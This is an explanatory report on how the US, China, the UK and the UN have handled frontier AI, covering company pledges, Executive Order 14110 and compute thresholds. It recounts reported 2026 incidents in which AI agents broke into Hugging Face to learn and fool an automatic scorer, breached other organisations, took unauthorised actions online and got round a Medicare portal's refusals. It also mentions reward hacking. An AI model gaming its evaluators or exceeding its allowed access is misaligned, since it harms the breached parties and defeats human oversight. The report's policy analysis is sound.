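# How governments have responded to frontier AI since 2023: the White House, China, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

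## What prompted governments to act, and how their responses can be compared

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have responded to the risks of these models in different ways. The White House has relied on promises from companies. China has written binding rules for services open to the public, while the United Kingdom has built a state institute to test models but has not backed it with legislation. The United Nations, which cannot regulate companies, has offered debate and shared scientific advice. Two periods of alarm did much to prompt these responses. The first, in spring 2023, was about what the models might eventually do, and the second came in summer 2026, when companies began to report what their models had done.

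Each government defines "frontier" AI differently. Australian ministers describe it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman. A model that fits this description this year may well not fit it in two years, which makes laws on frontier AI harder to draft.

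### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model on vast amounts of text, code and images. Whenever the model predicts poorly, their software adjusts the numbers slightly towards a better prediction. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The number of arithmetic operations involved is one of the few things officials can know about a model before anyone has used it, so some lawmakers have set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which duties apply.

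In a later phase of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks by trial and error and software scores each attempt, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely in future. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a familiar failure called reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way its trainers never intended.

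Staff or outside experts then test the model for dangerous abilities before its public release, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. To find the upper limit of those abilities, they may switch off the safeguards that customers would meet, so the model they test can be more dangerous than the one released. Companies release models in two main ways. A company can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, which allows it to refuse some requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the model's parameters, which makes the model "open-weight": anyone can run it, and no one can recall it. Companies also use models internally, before release or without releasing them at all, which is called internal deployment. Agents do some of that work. These are models with access to tools such as a web browser, and they take many steps towards a goal with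 little supervision.

A single model raises several kinds of risk because its skills are general. An owner can use a model's ability to find software flaws to fix them, but a thief can misuse the same ability equally well. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of such misuse on 22 June 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months.

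Loss of control can occur without a malicious user, when a model pursues a task by means its operators never authorised. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests models, has studied a form of this that it calls cheating, in which a model goes outside its task or breaks rules the testers have spelled out. According to a summary of the research on Mondaq (2026), a site for law firms' briefings, such cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. A model can also produce harmful content, such as propaganda or sexual images of real people, without accessing anyone else's computer. Filtering outputs is a sensible remedy for harmful content and some misuse, but it does nothing about an agent that runs inside a company's own network with the filters off.

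### Spring 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and it was probably many ministers' first contact with a model of this kind. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

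Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized the letter for a different reason. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. The dispute over which harms laws should address continues.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter, which would have halted their work for six months. The statement did not propose a remedy or call on anyone in particular to act. Governments now had a warning from the people building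 the models, but no incident yet to point to.

### Summer 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. Staff found no tampering with public models. They reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing whose model was involved.

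Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The company called the incident "unprecedented". The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that, the company added on 28 July, it had never meant to release. According to Forlini's chronology, taken from OpenAI's later report, the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, still unaware that its agents were responsible, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data. Its staff found the evidence of the agents' role only on 20 July.

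Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's request, all from the week of the attack. They found about 1,200 agents communicating with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had first written that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This motive is more awkward for regulators, because any pre-deployment evaluation depends on the examiner not being deceived.

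During the clean-up, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the models' filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers.

OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic to review its own test records. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began reading old transcripts on 23 July, had found three break-ins by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest break-in dated from April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. In its public account of 30 July, Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving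 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment at an outside partner, which left the models with internet access. State testing carries some of the same hazards as company testing. Anthropic's post also mentions an incident that AISI had reported on 4 August from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

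The Australian case had a large political effect, though it did little damage. On 23 September, in New York for the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that he did not believe at that stage that it had reached personal information. The breach dated from 18 June, when the agent was looking up figures on public medicine spending for OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent got round the portal's refusal of some requests and opened non-public files. The material it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

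Albanese complained about the delay. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the breach only in August. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox, and the national cyber security centre heard on 15 September. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic conceded to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell a government about such a breach, and both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

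The number of similar cases is unclear. Marles described the agent's visits to three other Australian sites as normal use, but iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported in November that the incident had affected other federal and state data repositories. Albanese spoke of dozens of further cases, and FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* lists the US Securities and Exchange Commission among the bodies whose sites agents had entered.

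### What a government can do

Calling a meeting is the easiest response, and it obliges nobody to act afterwards. A declaration puts a common position in writing. In September 2026, Australia and 21 other countries signed one in favour of global oversight of AI, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*. In a company pledge, or voluntary commitment, a named firm publicly tells a government what it will do, but the pledge creates no legal duty by itself.

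A reporting duty requires a firm to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, but otherwise leaves it free to build and sell. A firm that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has reason to include little detail. Australia's review of the Medicare case therefore recommended exploring legal protections for those who report, and the government accepted the recommendation, according to Piper Alderman. A pre-launch procedure requires the provider to satisfy an authority before the public can use the service, as under China's system of security assessment and filing.

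A ban forbids the activity outright. Members of the UK Parliament and the US Congress have proposed bans on artificial superintelligence, but neither proposal is law. The British bill, as Mondaq quotes it, defines superintelligence partly by a system's capability to neutralise or circumvent human authorities. A ban is harsher than a reporting duty, but a ban on systems that nobody has yet built may change less in a given year than a duty to report what existing systems have done.

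### Scope and enforceability

The labels "voluntary" and "binding" are too coarse for comparing measures this different. Two sets of questions allow a more precise comparison. The first is about scope, or what a measure covers. A measure may apply only to companies that signed it, to those above a certain size, or to all that operate in a country. It may define the models it covers by compute, capability or public availability. Measures can also differ in which harms they cover and in whether they apply at training, internal use or release, which may be many months apart.

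Enforceability is whether anyone can make a company comply with the measure. It depends on whether the measure imposes a duty, who can check that the company has met it, what sanction follows if it has not, and whether that sanction can reach a company whose staff, chips and money may all be in another country.

A company might promise a government that outsiders can test its most capable model before release. The promise covers only that company, which decides which of its models is the most capable. The testers can find only the harms they have the skill and time to look for, so a team of cyber security experts may pass a model that is good at writing propaganda. The promise also applies only at the stage before release, so it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company, as OpenAI's prototype was meant to.

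The promise is weaker on enforceability. It creates no legal duty by itself, although laws against deceiving customers may apply to a company that falsely claims to have allowed tests. Only people the company admits can check whether it has kept the promise, and they see what it chooses to show them. The sanction for breaking the promise is embarrassment, which can affect a company in any country, but only if someone discovers the breach.

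Australia's government proposes to turn the same promise into law. Under its plan of 10 November 2026, frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", iTnews reports. The rules would bind companies that wish to operate in Australia, so they would cover OpenAI, even for the conduct of an internal model, as long as it wants to keep selling there. Piper Alderman notes that the government has yet to settle which companies count as frontier companies, whether the test will depend on compute, capability or revenue, and what makes a risk serious. Ministers have been clearer about when the rules would apply. Security controls would cover all of development and deployment, though the outline does not fix when the outside evaluations would take place. Since a measure can be strict but narrow, or broad but weak,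 the four responses need to be compared both on their duties, checks and penalties and on which companies, risks and stages of development they cover.

### Timeline

A meeting called in response to an event is better evidence of alarm than one that was already scheduled, so the entries for meetings include a note on which kind each was.

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the letter asking for a pause.
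- 4 May 2023: the White House receives the heads of four AI companies (meeting called in answer to events).
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- 18 July 2023: the UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI (called in answer to events).
- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI take effect.
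- 1–2 November 2023: the UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (called in answer to events).
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the UK hold the second summit, in Seoul (already scheduled).
- 10–11 February 2025: France holds the third, in Paris (already scheduled).
- February 2026: India holds the fourth, in New Delhi (already scheduled).
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI says that its models broke into Hugging Face.
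- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses three breaches by its models.
- 23 September 2026: Albanese reveals the Medicare breach during the UN General Assembly's annual session (already scheduled).

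## The White House in 2023 and 2024: company pledges and an executive order

### The meeting of May 2023

The White House called in the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023, seven weeks after the release of GPT-4. Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Joe Biden stopped by and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*, an Associated Press report published by Beaver County Radio.

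According to the White House account of the meeting, officials wanted the companies to be more open with policymakers and the public about their systems. They also wanted ways to evaluate and verify that the systems were safe, and better protection against attackers. They asked the executives to follow two non-binding documents: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from 2022, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the federal standards agency NIST. TheGrio's *Vice President Harris meets with CEOs about risks of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. The executives promised only to keep talking to the administration.

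Officials had prepared the day's announcements before the meeting. The Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* lists three: $140 million for seven research institutes, draft guidance on the government's own use of AI, and a public test of several companies' models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. Only the convention test involved the companies' products. An official explained in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) that thousands of participants would check how well the models conformed to the same two voluntary documents.

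### The eight promises of July 2023

Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, Biden hosted seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to the eight promises set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

1. Red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Company staff and outside experts would test models for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, for hacking ability, for control of physical equipment, for the ability to copy themselves, and for social harms such as bias.
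2. Information sharing. The companies would work towards telling one another and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and would set up or join a forum for common standards.
3. Security of unreleased model weights. Only staff who needed the weights for their jobs would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws, through prizes, contests or existing "bug bounty" schemes.
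5. Labelling of AI-generated sound and images, by a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or a record of its origin. The companies would also offer tools to check whether their own systems had made a given item.
6. Public reports on significant new models, with their abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and effects on society.
7. Research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. The companies also promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children.
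8. Work on large problems such as cancer and climate change, together with support for training students and workers and for helping citizens understand the technology.

A clause at the head of the list limits any promise that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. Five of the eight promises (those on red-teaming, weights, rewards, labelling and public reports) contain this limit, so on the day of signing they covered no model that the public could use. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a new model only as capable as GPT-4 would also be excluded, and that specialised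 systems probably would be too.

The clause left unclear whether the frontier would stay where it was in July 2023 or move with each release. If it moved, those five promises would not cover a company's new model if it ranked behind a rival's. When Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own most advanced model. Without the change, several of the new signatories might have made promises that never applied to them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

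The promises were also narrow because the detailed red-teaming and reporting duties applied only to public releases. Those duties would not cover an internal model such as OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack. The promise to protect weights did cover unreleased models, but it was meant to prevent theft and leaks, and did not restrict what a model might do from inside the company.

The companies also did not say what they would do with a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not connect red-teaming to the decision to release a model. A company could apparently find a dangerous ability, disclose it, release the model anyway and still keep its pledge. The accompanying fact sheet allowed companies to publish a model's weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which Paul Scharre of CNAS called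 "a gaping hole". Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2 that same week, and within a day someone posted a version without its safeguards.

The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The text includes no end date or review schedule. If Congress never passed a law, the promises would formally continue.

### Why officials wanted pledges

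The main argument for the pledges was that companies could begin at once, while a bill had to pass both houses of Congress and a regulation needed months of drafting and consultation. The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said the pledges could provide some accountability in the meantime and serve as a framework for later rules.

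The small number of companies at the frontier also helped. Fist judged that the seven signatories included most of those with the expertise and computers to build the strongest models, so their pledges could cover much of the risk. The same approach would not have worked for specialised systems, which far more companies can build. Pledges are also easier to apply across borders than statutes, because companies that work in many countries can follow the same promises in all of them. The administration had consulted 20 other governments about the text before announcing it.

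The promises had some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that breaking the AI commitments could expose a signatory to the same charge. But the FTC would first have to establish what the company had promised, which is hard when the promise is to "work toward" something.

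Some immediately criticized this vagueness. The commitments mentioned outside oversight but did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, told the agency that many technology companies had failed to live up to voluntary pledges before. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that only Congress and federal regulators could set enforceable limits. Even Fist, who applauded the commitments, wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met them, especially on security, where a company's stated measures may be far too weak to prevent theft.

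### What outsiders could confirm

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

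The companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, or 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. (The text of the paper gives Palantir and Scale AI 37% each, but only the higher figures in its detailed table produce the published average.)

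The average scores by promise, which Wang and colleagues also calculated, differ even more:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of their points came by default |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
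| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk on the list |
| Work on large social problems | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme against insider threats |

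The figure for weights is 17% in the paper's abstract. It differs from the figure in the detailed table only because Palantir, which does not build frontier models, gets full marks by default in the table. Both results are poor, and the promise matters for security because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only the promise on public reports required publication, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some companies may also have scored zero on things they never promised, because the researchers scored each company on its flagship model without checking whether that model was powerful enough to fall under the July clause.

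In other places the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers acknowledge that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score also does not show that the pledge changed anything. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded five days after the July announcement. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight companies that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group was already doing, and they could not tell what any company would have done without the pledges.

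The evidence that the commitments were vague is stronger. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, about a quarter, and the researchers say ambiguous wording was a main reason. Voters and journalists who haven't studied the text closely are unlikely to do better at judging whether a company has kept its word. The critics were therefore right that outsiders could not check much of what the companies had promised, though the study does not show that the companies broke those promises. An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review*, which relied on the companies' own answers, found a similar pattern, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information.

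Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, promises tailored to what each company does, and regular public reports. The reports would take little effort. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments, including those it made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to the steps it has taken.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the promised executive order on 30 October 2023. It gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Most of the tasks concerned the government itself, but one part of the order placed a duty on AI companies.

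Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information, so he didn't need a new vote in Congress. Wilfully refusing to provide information under the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, whereas the July pledges carried no penalty. Republicans in the House of Representatives objected to this use of the Act and held a hearing in March 2024 on what they called White House overreach.

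Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met this definition even if the version that customers used had safeguards.

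Each company had to report three kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- its current and planned training, with the measures that protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers they revealed.

Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Much of this matched the July promises on red-teaming and weights, but the order required companies to give the information to the government. It also applied earlier, because companies had to report planned training, even if they never released the model. Officials could therefore learn of a model before it existed. The reporting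 section did not require a licence or set a safety standard, so under that section a company could report an alarming test result and continue its work.

### Counting to 10²⁶

The order used a compute threshold to decide which models to cover. Until the commerce secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

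A simple formula gives a good estimate of this number for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. When the model processes one token to predict the next, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust each parameter after the prediction takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

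The largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is a little over a third of the threshold, so one of the largest open-weight models of its time did not trigger the reporting duty. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would use about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its developer would have had to report.

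The estimate is rougher for some newer models. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. Reinforcement learning adds operations that the formula leaves out, because the model must generate many attempts for the software to score. The bigger weakness is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. As developers find more efficient methods, they can reach the same ability with less arithmetic, and a dangerous model may eventually fall below a threshold it would once have exceeded. The order allowed for this by requiring the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions regularly.

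The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. This covered specialised systems that the July promises had probably left out. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if its machines shared one data centre with fast connections and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or less than 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs slower, but the hardware and model thresholds were clearly connected, because the hardware reports would show who could train a reportable model even if nobody had yet announced one.

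### What the government carried out

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report their safety test results. Companies sent these reports only to the department, so outsiders cannot judge how many filed or how candid they were. That September the department proposed a permanent rule, with quarterly reports and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but did not finish it before Biden left office. A proposal to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers also remained a draft.

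The administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, which drafted guidance for developers on managing the misuse of their models. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to examine their models directly. Because of these agreements, only those two companies earned the point for sharing information with the government in the study by Wang and colleagues.

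President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one, as a first step towards a policy with fewer demands on companies. The promises of July 2023, which were not legally binding, remained in place.

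## The White House since 2025: repeal, then a voluntary accord

### Leadership first

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for it. The aim has not changed since. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents AI as a race in which whoever builds the largest industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

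Officials therefore see no need for a new AI regulator at home and refuse to accept an international one. They argue that agencies that already supervise medicines, banks or aircraft can deal with AI in those fields. This argument works better for a medical chatbot than for a frontier model, whose general skills fall within no single agency's field. On international regulation, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

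The promised plan, America's AI Action Plan, appeared on 23 July 2025. It contained more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Trump signed three orders to go with it. They covered political bias in AI that the government buys, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. None of the orders placed a safety duty on frontier developers, but the plan asked officials to work with them to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyber attacks and help with weapons.

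The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. The Action Plan then told agencies to take a state's AI rules into account when awarding AI-related funds. After an attempt to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill failed, Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. The order could not repeal state laws, and California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026 as planned.

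### The renamed safety institute

The US AI Safety Institute survived the repeal under other names. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In official American documents, "super intelligence" now covers the whole field, from simple chatbots to the hypothetical systems that the British and American bans are about.

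CAISI is still part of NIST. The Commerce Department made it the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, but CAISI has no power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Its staff examine models for dangerous abilities in cyber security, biology and chemistry, assess foreign models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and help write voluntary standards. The department also asked it to represent American interests against foreign rules that officials consider burdensome.

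The institute's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is very little for an institute that must compete with AI companies for specialists and pay for computing time. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, members of Congress are likely to ask how the two renamings changed the institute's mission, and whether recent changes in leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

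### Early access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so they could repair their defences first. The White House was by then considering some form of government review of models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says an early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory.

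Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. It gave the agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework under which a company would give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft Trump had rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, welcomed the change because companies could fit the review around their other preparations and release on time. He also wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

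The order works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency, after consulting other cyber security officials, sets a classified benchmark. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may offer the government access to that model.
3. Officials and the developer choose trusted partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The new test is more sensible than Biden's crude compute threshold because it measures the ability that worries officials. But a company could calculate whether a model would cross Biden's threshold, and outsiders can't know where the new one is. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the partner provision against companies in dispute with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a dispute. The Pentagon had moved in March to label it a supply-chain risk after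 a contract negotiation failed, and Anthropic had sued.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September CBS News reported that the government had still not published it. Nobody outside the government and the participating companies could therefore say exactly what those companies had agreed to do.

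The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of new models, and its opening section opposes stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two models.

### The restriction of Fable 5

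The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 went to a limited group of customers, while Fable 5 was open to the public with extra safeguards. Fable 5's software redirected certain requests, including some about cyber security and biology, to a different model.

On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate American from foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

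Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that might let users search for software vulnerabilities. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. A senior official, speaking to Fox Business, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can send an individual company a confidential "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports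 to China.

The extension to people inside the country relies on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say a chatbot user has received the technology, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. BIS itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

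The government will probably reply that access could give away some of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a vast number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the rules on deemed exports do not cover the compiled version. By analogy, the possibility of distillation would not be enough to make access a deemed export.

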